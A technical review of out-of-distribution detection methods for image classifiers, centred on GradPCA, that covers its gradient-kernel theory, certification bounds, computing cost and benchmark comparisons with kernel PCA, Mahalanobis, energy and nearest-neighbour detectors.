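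In this layer, a logit's gradient is just the activation vector h, placed in that logit's own row of weights. The gradient of the summed logits is therefore (h, h, …, h), with one copy of h per class. Repeating every vector the same number of times does not change any angle, so the score becomes

s(x) = ‖𝒫_h(h(x) − h̄)‖ / ‖h(x) − h̄‖

where h̄ is the mean activation vector and 𝒫_h projects onto the span of the centred class means of the activations. If the default reduction is the sum or the average, GradPCA in its default form is a principal component analysis of activations and needs no backward pass.

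The gradient of the largest logit contains h in the predicted class's row and zeros everywhere else. Two inputs with different predicted classes therefore have a kernel value of exactly zero, even in an untrained network. Because the kernel is block-diagonal by construction, the blocks are not evidence of alignment. Training can still make the activations within each class similar. Here too, the score depends only on the activations and the predicted class.

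This weakens two of the arguments for GradPCA. Seleznova and colleagues expect gradients to be harder to imitate than activations, for example with adversarial inputs, because gradients have many more dimensions. But in the default version, an attacker who reproduces the activations and the prediction of an ID image also reproduces its gradient. Seleznova and colleagues also object that GradOrth applies the main directions of activations to gradients without formal justification. For last-layer weights there is a justification, because the gradient is the activations multiplied by another factor.

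Gradients from earlier layers contain more than the last activations, but the sum of the logits is an odd choice of output to differentiate there. If W_c is the classifier's row of weights for class c and h is the vector of last activations, this sum is (Σ_c W_c) · h plus a constant. In cross-entropy training, the loss changes row c in proportion to the error on class c, and the errors of all classes add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes Σ_c W_c, apart from shrinking it through weight decay. If the rows started out random, the summed logits are still a random combination of the activations. The gradient of this combination may differ between classes, because the layers below have learned to separate them, but the usual account of alignment concerns outputs that learn the labels, which the largest logit does and the sum does not.

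### Memory and speed

Computing the class means takes about as long as one epoch of training. With a ResNetV2-50 on a single RTX A6000 GPU, it took 2 minutes for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 90 for ImageNet. Class means estimated from a tenth of the ImageNet training images matched the AUROC obtained with all of them.

Memory grows with the number of stored directions times the length of each one. In the final layer, the length is also proportional to the number of classes, so ten times as many classes take a hundred times as much memory. For ImageNet, the maximum is about 7.5 GB. Keeping fewer directions saves memory but can reduce accuracy. In one ImageNet network, lowering the cut-off from 99% to 90% reduced the number of directions from 432 to 132 and AUROC from 90.2% to 87.5%. If the default reduction is the sum, each stored vector repeats the same 2,048 numbers a thousand times, and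 storing them once per vector would take only about 8 MB in total.

At test time, the speeds in images per second were:

| Dataset and network | GradPCA | MSP | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNetV2-50 | 2,654 | 2,831 | 449 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 2,440 | 5,565 | 1,462 |
| ImageNet, ResNetV2-101 | 103 | 459 | 88 |
| ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 | 128 | 475 | 89 |

Seleznova and colleagues describe GradPCA as comparable in speed to MSP on CIFAR. This is true for the ResNetV2-50, but MSP was more than twice as fast on the ResNet-34. GradPCA ran in a different software framework from most of the other detectors, so small differences in speed mean little. Seleznova and colleagues attribute the larger gap on ImageNet mainly to the size of the final layer's weight matrix.

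### When a gradient proves that an input is OOD

Seleznova and colleagues also prove conditions under which a detector of this kind cannot raise a false alarm. Let S be the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over the ID distribution. The range of S is the smallest subspace that contains the gradients of practically all ID inputs. They show that if g is continuous at x and g(x) has any component outside this range, then x lies outside the region where ID inputs can occur.

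To prove this, let v be the component of g(x) outside the range. Then vᵀSv, the average of (v · g)² over ID inputs, is zero, so v · g must be zero for almost all of them. At x itself, v · g(x) = ‖v‖², which is positive, and by continuity v · g is also positive for all inputs sufficiently close to x. If x were a possible ID input, some share of the ID inputs would be among these neighbours and would make the average positive, contradicting vᵀSv = 0.

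The result holds for any feature vector, including activations, and makes no assumption about the OOD distribution. A gradient inside the range does not establish whether the input is ID or OOD, as the example (4, 0, 0) shows. A certified input may still belong to a known class, since a familiar object with an unfamiliar appearance may also lie outside the region of ID inputs. The continuity condition excludes inputs at which a ReLU unit is just switching on or off. If the reduction is the largest logit, the condition also excludes inputs exactly on the border between two predicted classes.

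Nobody knows S exactly, and an estimate from training images cannot simply take its place. With fewer images than parameters, their gradients leave some directions empty, and a new ID gradient will usually have a small component there. The condition would then flag nearly every ID input. The robust version of the theorem allows for this error. Suppose that S has rank C, that λ is its smallest nonzero eigenvalue and that the estimate Ŝ differs from S by at most ε, measured by the largest stretch that the difference S − Ŝ applies to any unit vector. Projecting g(x) onto the top C eigenvectors of Ŝ gives the squared ratio

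s_PCA(x) = ‖𝒫̂g(x)‖² / ‖g(x)‖²

and x is certain to be OOD if

s_PCA(x) < 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε)

The fraction bounds how far the estimated subspace can tilt away from the true one. An error of size ε can cause a large tilt if the weakest true direction is barely stronger than the error. The guaranteed gap between the two is λ − ε, and the Davis-Kahan theorem from matrix theory bounds the tilt by 2ε divided by this gap. The ratio changes by no more than the tilt, so if the estimated ratio is below 1 by more than this bound, the true ratio is also below 1 and the sufficient condition applies.

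The threshold falls quickly as the error grows:

| ε as a share of λ | OOD is certain if s_PCA is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.14 |
| one third | 0 |

At ε = λ/3, the fraction is (2λ/3)/(2λ/3) = 1 and the threshold is zero. A squared ratio cannot be negative, so the theorem certifies no input when ε is at or above this value. If ε exceeds λ, the formula gives a threshold above 1, but the proof no longer applies because the gap has disappeared. Another theorem shows that the sampling error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples. This bound contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a numerical value of ε for a particular dataset.

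Unlike the algorithm, the theorems compute the score without subtracting the mean gradient, and they square the ratio. In the worked example, the uncentred class means span the whole plane of the first two parameters, so the gradient (2.2, 2.1, 1) has a squared ratio of 9.25/10.25 ≈ 0.90. GradPCA gives this gradient a score of 0.07, which is highly abnormal, but with an error of 10% of λ, the theorem would not certify the input as out-of-distribution.

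The mismatch is easy to repair by applying the theorems to the centred gradient g(x) − ḡ, since they hold for any feature vector. The matrix S and the values of λ, ε and the rank must then come from centred gradients, and the threshold applies to the square of GradPCA's score. For the same input, the squared score is about 0.005, well below 0.78.

Seleznova and colleagues also note that the method can work only if the rank of S is smaller than the number of dimensions spanned by the gradients of all possible inputs, so that some inputs can have gradients outside the span of the ID gradients. Otherwise, every input scores 1. Nobody applies the method to logits because a trained classifier's logits for its own C classes already fill all C dimensions.

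The condition can also fail for activations. A ResNet-34 has 512 activations in its last layer, and the means of the 1,000 ImageNet classes could span all 512 dimensions. In that case, if the reduction is the sum, GradPCA would have to discard some components to detect anything.

The paper's example of an ideal feature map violates the condition. The map assigns a fixed vector v to every ID input and zero to every OOD input. All its values lie on one line, the range of S, so no input has a component outside that range. The score for OOD inputs is therefore zero divided by zero. Assigning OOD inputs a vector at right angles to v would correct the example.

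### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

The robust certificate requires S to have rank exactly C. Real gradients vary within a class, and if this variation extends in every direction, S has full rank and the certificate does not apply. Seleznova and colleagues include departures from the ideal block structure among the errors that ε can account for. This is correct only if the departures come entirely from the estimate and not from the ID gradients themselves.

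The three-value kernel from the start of this section shows why GradPCA needs an empirical threshold. With many images per class, the centred class means have a squared length of 0.63, spread over nine directions with an eigenvalue of 0.07 each. Variation within classes adds a squared length of 0.2. Suppose this is spread evenly over 100 other directions, giving an eigenvalue of 0.002 each. If S is built from the class means and the variation is treated as error, ε is 0.002 and the threshold is 1 − 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.94. A typical ID input has a squared score of only 0.63/0.83 ≈ 0.76, so the certificate would declare it OOD. This happens because variation that is negligible in any single direction can add up to a quarter of the squared length of a centred gradient.

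Weak class directions also limit the guarantee. In the ImageNet network where 568 directions contained 99% of the variation between class means, the remaining 431 shared the last 1%, averaging about 0.002% each, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most that large. If the theorem had to cover all 999 directions, it would guarantee nothing unless ε were below about 0.0008% of the total. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use with a thousand classes, although the score may still separate ID from OOD inputs.

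One experiment also suggests that ID gradients have structure beyond the class means. A variant called GradPCA-Batch applies principal component analysis to the gradients of up to 5,000 individual training images. If ID gradients varied only between classes, this would give the same subspace as using the class means. For a CIFAR-10 network pretrained on a larger dataset, the variant raised average AUROC over six OOD sets from 96.0% to 99.3%. For a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-10, the gain was less than one point. The variant has to store thousands of gradients, so Seleznova and colleagues used it only on CIFAR-10.

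Alignment also differs between layers. Earlier studies found it weak in the first layers and often strongest in intermediate ones. When Seleznova and colleagues applied GradPCA to each of the four blocks of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, average AUROC from the first block to the last was 44%, 54%, 96% and 91%, compared with 93% for the default version. The third block's result is better evidence that gradients are useful than any result from the default version, because this block's gradients are not just copies of the last activations. But only the OOD results showed which block was best, and in the pretrained network it was the fourth.

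Weak alignment plausibly explains why the early blocks fail, but it does not explain every difference. In the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, two neighbouring units of the third block reached 97% and 83%. Alignment that strengthens gradually with depth would not produce such a jump.

Label noise provides a cruder test. Seleznova and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing a share of the labels, which should disrupt the correspondence between gradients and true classes:

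| Labels changed | Test accuracy | Average AUROC of GradPCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 41% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 12% | 49.6% |

The theory predicts this decline, but most detectors would probably get worse on a network that has learned so little. Measuring alignment at each noise level would have made its role clearer. With clean labels, training the same network from ten random seeds gave average AUROCs between 86.2% and 89.8%, so the result does not depend on a lucky seed.

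Alignment describes ID gradients and does not imply that OOD gradients leave the subspace, which detection also requires. GradPCA may, like FSSD, accept the wolf as a dog if the wolf's gradient is close to the huskies' class mean. Seleznova and colleagues list the separation of OOD gradients from the subspace as their main assumption. They say that it may not always hold, but that users can test it, unlike the implicit assumptions of many other detectors. Such a test requires examples of the OOD inputs in question.

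GradPCA shares two further limitations with the Mahalanobis detector. It needs labels for the ID data, although Seleznova and colleagues suggest that clustering or a model's own predictions could replace them. It also applies only to classification, because the blocks in the kernel come from the classes. A network that predicts a continuous quantity, such as TaxiNet's estimate of an aircraft's position, has no class means.

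## Kernel detectors against confidence and distance detectors

Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA with 14 other detectors on six benchmarks. The benchmarks paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) with two networks, one pretrained on a larger collection and one trained only on the ID data. All the detectors ran on the same networks, so the results can be compared directly.

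### Networks, images and settings

The pretrained networks first learned to classify images from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and then continued training on the ID data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pretrained network is a ResNetV2-50 and the network without pretraining is a ResNet-34. For ImageNet, they are a ResNetV2-101 and a ResNetV2-50, respectively.

With CIFAR as ID data, the OOD images are SVHN house numbers, textures, and scenes from Places, iSUN and two versions of LSUN. With ImageNet as ID data, they are textures, scenes from Places and SUN, and plants from iNaturalist. The ID test images for ImageNet come from ImageNetV2, a later set of photographs from the same thousand classes, so they may differ slightly from the training images.

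The baselines include the confidence and distance detectors introduced earlier, the largest logit, ReAct, and three gradient methods: GAIA, GradOrth and the projected gradients of Wu and colleagues. Four others are new here:

- DICE removes 70% of the last layer's weights before it scores the logits.
- NCI projects the centred activations onto the weight vector of the predicted class.
- Revisited PCA applies principal component analysis to the activations and adjusts the usual reconstruction error.
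- Kernel PCA, a method by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, transforms the activations nonlinearly before the principal component analysis.

Every detector kept the same settings on all six benchmarks, which avoided tuning each one to a particular OOD set but probably weakened some of the baselines. ODIN's average AUROC was within 0.1 points of the largest logit's on every benchmark, as expected without ODIN's pixel shift, so the runs probably left the shift out. The nearest-neighbour detector searched only 10,000 training images. On ImageNet that is about ten per class, and the detector used ten neighbours, so even an ordinary image probably had neighbours from other classes. DICE had an advantage on ImageNet because its 70% setting is known to work well there.

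### Results on the six benchmarks

The first table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the OOD sets. "Pre" marks the pretrained networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, pre | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, pre | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, pre | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.2 | 90.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 61.7 | 71.5 |
| ODIN | 80.7 | 90.8 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy | 78.0 | 90.9 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 67.6 | 83.9 |
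| ReAct | 35.1 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 21.0 | 61.4 | 82.5 |
| DICE | 34.7 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 91.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 43.6 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 99.0 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| NCI | 96.4 | 95.3 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| GAIA-A | 94.0 | 96.2 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 47.4 | 87.9 |
| GAIA-Z | 73.5 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 88.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| GradOrth | 79.7 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 85.5 | 66.1 | 90.3 |
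| Projected gradients | 93.2 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| Revisited PCA | 91.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 87.4 |
| Kernel PCA | 95.4 (doubtful) | 93.7 | 95.4 | 87.7 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| GradPCA | 96.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |

Seleznova and colleagues emphasize GradPCA's consistency, and the table supports this. GradPCA never falls below 82%, while every other detector falls below 79% at least once. Its mean over the six benchmarks is 90.2%, ahead of kernel PCA at 88.3% and Revisited PCA at 87.3%. However, the claim that GradPCA ranks among the top three in virtually every setting is too strong. Counting all the baselines, it ranks in the top three on four of the six benchmarks, but fourth on CIFAR-10 with the pretrained network and sixth on CIFAR-10 without pretraining.

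Several baselines do worse than chance on some networks. ReAct's AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 21%, so it usually ranks an OOD image as more normal than an ID image. Energy without ReAct's clipping reaches 84% on the same network. The Mahalanobis detector averages 43.6% on ImageNet, with 92% on textures but only 23% to 31% on plants and scenes.

FPR95 gives a less favourable picture of GradPCA. The table shows a selection of the detectors, again in per cent:

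| Detector | CIFAR-10, pre | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, pre | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, pre | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 34.2 | 47.2 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 88.1 | 75.7 |
| Energy | 49.4 | 31.0 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| DICE | 99.9 | 32.7 | 28.3 | 71.3 | 84.4 | 29.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.4 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 73.2 | 62.0 | 81.1 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 4.9 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
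| GAIA-Z | 66.3 | 12.8 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 75.0 |
| Revisited PCA | 25.0 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 60.4 | 64.4 | 44.8 |
| Kernel PCA | 23.1 (doubtful) | 39.2 | 23.1 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| GradPCA | 20.2 | 36.8 | 27.9 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 36.6 |

GradPCA, Revisited PCA and kernel PCA all wrongly accept about 43% of OOD images on average, so GradPCA's lead in AUROC does not carry over to this measure. On the two CIFAR networks without pretraining, even Energy accepts fewer OOD images than GradPCA.

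The AUROC and FPR95 rankings differ most on ImageNet with the pretrained network, where GradPCA has the best AUROC but only the fourth-best FPR95. On scenes, GradPCA has a higher AUROC than kernel PCA (79% compared with 65% on SUN, and 72% compared with 60% on Places), but it still accepts 75% of SUN images and 83% of Places images at the FPR95 threshold. On textures, GradPCA accepts 61% and kernel PCA 29%. Removing small gradient entries lowers GradPCA's average FPR95 on this benchmark from 66% to 56%, but Seleznova and colleagues chose the share of entries to remove because it helped most on the same benchmark.

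Differences of one or two points in these tables mean little, because each benchmark uses only one network, and changing only the random seed moved GradPCA's average AUROC by up to almost four points on the VGG16.

### The effect of pretraining

Distance detectors did better on the pretrained networks. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 8 points higher on CIFAR-10, 7 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 31 points higher on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was higher by 5, 8 and 12 points, respectively. The energy detector's AUROC was 13 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 16 points lower on ImageNet, and only slightly higher on CIFAR-100.

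GradPCA is a mixed case. Its AUROC was higher with pretraining on both CIFAR datasets but 8 points lower on ImageNet. Its lead over Energy was larger with pretraining on all three:

| ID data | GradPCA's lead, pretrained | GradPCA's lead, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 14.5 | 6.4 |

A plausible reason is that pretrained features contain information that the final classifier doesn't need. A network trained only to classify dog breeds doesn't have to learn what distinguishes a wolf from a husky. If a network was first pretrained on categories that included wolves, its features may still distinguish the two.

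For example, suppose the network has two features and the classifier uses only the first. A husky at (5, 0) and a wolf at (5, 4) then get identical logits, so no confidence detector can separate them, but a distance detector can use the gap of 4 in the second feature. This explains why pretraining might help distance detectors and not confidence detectors, but it does not explain why Energy got worse. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that confidence detectors rely on, but they did not test this.

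The paper's results support using distance and subspace detectors mainly with pretrained networks. One sentence in the paper recommends them for networks without pretraining, but this contradicts the results and the rest of the discussion.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the paired networks also differ in architecture or depth. The pattern does not hold for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. On this network, Energy reached an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 88.4% for nearest neighbours and 88.3% for Mahalanobis. GradPCA scored highest, at 91.4%, but the test did not include kernel PCA, Revisited PCA or the other gradient methods.

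Pretraining also makes it less clear which inputs count as OOD. ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of plants, animals and scenes, so the pretraining data may include images similar to the OOD test images. The test images fall outside the classifier's labels, but the network may already have learned features for them. Good detection on such a network does not show that the detector would recognize inputs of a kind absent from both the pretraining data and the classifier's training data.

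### Kernel PCA on activations

A gradient detector takes more computation than one that uses activations, so it needs some advantage to justify its use. Kernel PCA is a demanding comparison because it also looks for a subspace of ID data but uses only the last hidden layer's activations. Ordinary PCA projects an activation vector onto the main directions of the ID activations and uses the length of the remainder, the reconstruction error, as the score. Earlier work had found that this error separates ID from OOD inputs poorly. Fang and colleagues, who started from this failure, attribute it to a nonlinear boundary between the two groups, which a flat subspace cannot follow.

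Their choice of kernel comes from the nearest-neighbour detector, which gets noticeably worse if the activations are not scaled to length one. The method therefore has three steps:

1. It scales the activations to length one, z = h/‖h‖.
2. It maps z to M random cosine features, ψᵢ(z) = √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢ · z + uᵢ), with Gaussian vectors ωᵢ and phases uᵢ spread evenly over a full turn.
3. It applies ordinary PCA to the vectors ψ(z) of the training images and uses the reconstruction error of a new input as its OOD score.

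The inner product of two such vectors approximates the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), by the same averaging argument as for the shift-invariant tangent kernel. With γ = 0.5, the similarity is 1 for two activation vectors in the same direction, 0.37 for two at right angles and 0.14 for two in opposite directions. A Gaussian kernel without the scaling in step 1 performed very badly.

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a follow-up by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), explains why the scaling matters. ID and OOD activations often have different lengths, and PCA subtracts the ID mean from both. Suppose the ID activations are (8, 1), (8, −1), (12, 1) and (12, −1). Their mean is (10, 0), and they vary most along the first axis. If PCA keeps only that axis, each ID vector has a reconstruction error of 1. A short OOD vector (2, 0.8) has an error of 0.8, so it looks more normal than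 any ID vector, although its direction is further from the first axis than any of theirs.

After scaling to length one, the ID vectors vary most along the second axis instead. Keeping that axis gives an error of 0.002 for each ID vector and 0.066 for the OOD vector, so the error now distinguishes it. GradPCA's score would not correct the mistake in this example because it divides by length only after subtracting the mean. The subtraction turns the OOD vector into (−8, 0.8), whose cosine with the first axis is 0.995, and the ID vector (12, 1) into (2, 1), whose cosine is 0.894.

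Kernel PCA also needs less computation than a full nearest-neighbour search. Comparing one image's 2,048 activations with those of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. For kernel PCA, computing 4,096 cosine features takes about 8 million, and the projection adds at most 17 million.

The 2025 paper adds a second way to approximate the kernel, the Nyström method. It compares each input with a small set of training examples, called landmarks, instead of using random cosines. Fang and colleagues use the network's confidence to choose more landmarks near the boundary of the in-distribution data, and report better detection with less computation. They also experiment with learning the kernel instead of fixing it in advance.

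In the six-benchmark comparison, kernel PCA beat GradPCA in AUROC on CIFAR-100 with both networks and on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, by about one point each time. GradPCA won on ImageNet by three points with pretraining and by almost 12 without it. The choice of γ may explain part of GradPCA's lead on ImageNet. Seleznova and colleagues report that kernel PCA is highly sensitive to γ, and they tried only 0.5, 1 and 3. The smallest value gave the best results on ImageNet, so an even smaller one might have done better.

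The sixth comparison, on CIFAR-10 with pretraining, is unusable. Kernel PCA's results on each dataset are almost identical to its results in the CIFAR-100 table, which suggests a copying error. The CIFAR-10 row is probably the wrong one, because the results fit CIFAR-100 better. On resized LSUN images, kernel PCA has an FPR95 of 56% in both tables, while the nearest-neighbour detector has 60% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figure of 95.4% is also uncertain until someone repeats the run.

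GradPCA's default score depends only on the activations and at most the predicted class, so its lead on ImageNet does not show that gradients contain information that activations lack. GradPCA and kernel PCA therefore process nearly the same information in different ways. For example, only GradPCA uses the training labels to compute class means.

Gradients from earlier layers are a better test. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, GradPCA reached an AUROC of 97.2% with one unit of the third block, compared with 95.4% for kernel PCA. On the CIFAR-10 network without pretraining, it reached 96.4% with the third block, compared with 93.7% for kernel PCA. On CIFAR-100 without pretraining, the best of the tested units only matched kernel PCA. But Seleznova and colleagues identified these layers from the OOD results, and kernel PCA used only the last layer's activations. Running kernel PCA on the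 activations of the same earlier layers would show whether the gain comes from the gradients or from the choice of layer.

### No density model and no ensemble

The baselines include neither a density model of the inputs nor a deep ensemble, and Seleznova and colleagues do not explain why. Their theory suggests a reason for omitting the density model. The ideal likelihood-based detector flags an input x if x is more probable under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. Changing the OOD distribution could therefore change whether x counts as ID or OOD, even though the classifier's prediction for x stays the same. Seleznova and colleagues prefer to look for the region where ID inputs can occur.

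A density model could also target that region by flagging only inputs of very low density, so the argument does not make the experiment pointless. Nalisnick and colleagues found high likelihoods for SVHN images, which is a stronger reason to expect poor results. The comparison does include one density in feature space, given by the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians.

The omission may also have practical reasons. All 14 baselines can use a single trained classifier, whereas a density model is a separate network and an ensemble needs several classifiers. For the pretrained networks, even a small ensemble would require several rounds of fine-tuning, and if its members started from the same pretrained weights, their predictions might differ too little.

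It is therefore unknown whether GradPCA would beat an ensemble of the same networks, or whether a user with the computing power for five networks should prefer the ensemble. For CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on SVHN, separate papers report similar AUROCs: 90.3% for GradPCA on the ResNet-34 and 90.0% for the WideResNet ensemble of Kobayashi and colleagues. The networks differ too much for these results to show that the methods are equally good.

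### The same methods in other hands

Seleznova and colleagues, who developed GradPCA, ran this comparison. Their results for rival gradient methods show how much a detector's measured performance can change when another group tests it. Behpour and colleagues reported that GradOrth improved on strong baselines. In Seleznova and colleagues' tests, it had an FPR95 of 96% on ImageNet with the pretrained network, about the same as random ranking, although it came second in AUROC on the other ImageNet network. Seleznova's group wrote their own version of GradOrth from the paper's description because no official code was available.

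The method of Wu and colleagues also did much worse in the comparison than they had reported. They reported an AUROC of 95.5% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 with ReAct. In the comparison, the method scored 73.6% and 78.0% on the two ImageNet networks, with Energy in place of ReAct. For GAIA, Seleznova and colleagues used the original code but could not reproduce the published results on a standard ResNet-34, because those results came from a specially trained one.

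These differences do not prove that either side made a mistake, since they used different networks and settings. But they mean that GradPCA's results could change in someone else's experiment. The networks and datasets needed to repeat the comparison are public. Repeating it would also take little computing time by the standards of the field, since Seleznova and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took less than 60 hours on one graphics card.

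### What an FPR95 of 27.9% means in use

On CIFAR-100 with the pretrained network, GradPCA's average FPR95 is 27.9%. Suppose a system with this detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD and come in equal shares from the six OOD sets. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs gives roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD inputs | 72 | 28 |
| 9,900 ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

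Only 72 of the 567 flagged inputs are OOD, so about seven in eight alarms are false. OOD inputs make up 0.3% of the accepted inputs, down from 1% of all inputs. MSP, with an FPR95 of 69.0%, would flag only 31 of the OOD inputs, with the same 495 false alarms.

Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 495 false alarms and only 100 correct ones, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs however good the detector is. A threshold that accepts 99% of ID inputs would reduce the false alarms to 99, but we cannot tell from FPR95 how many OOD inputs the detector would still catch. Most alarms would be correct if OOD inputs were more common. With 1,000 OOD inputs among the 10,000, the original threshold would flag about 721 of them and 450 ID inputs.

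The average also hides large differences between OOD sets. GradPCA would flag about 97 of 100 texture images but about 43 of 100 iSUN scenes.

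## Shifts on which the detectors fail

The textures and iSUN scenes on which GradPCA performed unevenly look quite unlike the training images. Unknown classes that resemble the training images are harder to detect. When the class is familiar and only the appearance has changed, it is not clear that a detector should flag the input.

### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

A CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for camels, so any label it gives a picture of a camel is wrong. An ideal detector would flag every such picture, even if the camel looks much like a horse.

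The near-OOD sets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark test this. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran 22 detectors with the benchmark's networks and protocol. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ASH sets small activations to zero before computing the energy, and PLF, the group's own method, passes each activation through a piecewise linear function with seven parameters:

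| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| PLF | 89.5 | 92.4 | 78.2 | 96.2 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 |

All seven detectors did worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. The gap is largest on ImageNet, but part of that gap arises because Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets into near and far by how well earlier detectors performed on them.

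GradNorm was the only detector in the comparison that uses parameter gradients. It was competitive on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than chance, even on far-OOD images. With ten classes, its score is roughly the product of MSP − 1/10 and the length of the activations. MSP alone reached 88%, so the activation lengths must have made the ranking worse, probably because OOD images had longer activations in these networks.

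There is little evidence that the other gradient methods work well on near-OOD classes. At best, they did slightly better than comparable detectors that use activations, and the six GradPCA benchmarks contain no near-OOD pair. Detectors can also fail on far-OOD images, as small ensembles did on SVHN, where their results were near chance.

There is a specific reason to expect GradPCA to miss some of these classes. Suppose a camel's gradient is a mixture of class means, g(x) = Σ_c a_c g^c, with weights that add up to one. After centring,

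g(x) − ḡ = Σ_c a_c (g^c − ḡ)

If a camel's gradient is a weighted average of the "horse" and "deer" class means, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then its centred gradient lies in the span of the centred class means. GradPCA therefore gives the camel the highest possible score of 1 if it keeps all the components. A distance detector might flag the camel, because its gradient would be well away from both class means. Near-OOD classes are the most likely to produce such mixtures because they share parts and textures with several known classes.

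Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the best detector depends on the network. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks, trained from scratch in three ways, and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using four ID datasets. They clustered the OOD datasets into near, mid and far using distances measured with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors. SVHN was mid for CIFAR but far for TinyImageNet. In each setting, they counted every score that was statistically indistinguishable from the best as a winner.

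On the VGG-13 networks, Energy and the largest logit won most consistently on near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the distance grew. The pattern was different on the transformers, where the reconstruction error of kernel PCA was among the winners on mid shifts for three of the four ID datasets. This version of kernel PCA, from Fang and colleagues, works on activations. The comparison included no detectors based on the NTK.

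On the transformers, GradNorm was among the winners for far shifts from TinyImageNet. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected the activations onto the main directions of the predicted class before computing the score, GradNorm was among the winners in four settings instead of one. GradOrth uses a similar projection, but with one subspace for all classes.

The study also found that gradient and reconstruction scores did relatively better in networks with weak neural collapse. NTK alignment can occur without neural collapse, but the study measured only collapse, and GradNorm ignores the direction of the gradient, so this result does not establish a link between alignment and the better scores.

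### Familiar classes with a new appearance

For a classifier, the ideal detector would flag blur only when it causes a mistake. An alarm could prevent a mistake if blur leads the network to label a dog "cat", but it serves little purpose if the network still labels the dog "dog".

Existing benchmarks take simpler positions. Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test counts all such images as ID. Mondal and colleagues count them all as OOD, because the network may be unreliable on them. They tested 21 detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with settings tuned on unknown classes. Their eight test sets include two kinds of adversarial attack, AutoAttack and PGD, and images from two generators, Stable Diffusion and BigGAN. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

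| Shifted images | MSP | Energy | k-nearest neighbours | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 58.5 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions such as noise | 78.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-R, changes of style | 80.5 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 69.7 |
| AutoAttack | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| PGD | 62.5 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 53.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 55.4 |
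| BigGAN | 41.4 | 42.4 | 37.9 | 75.6 |
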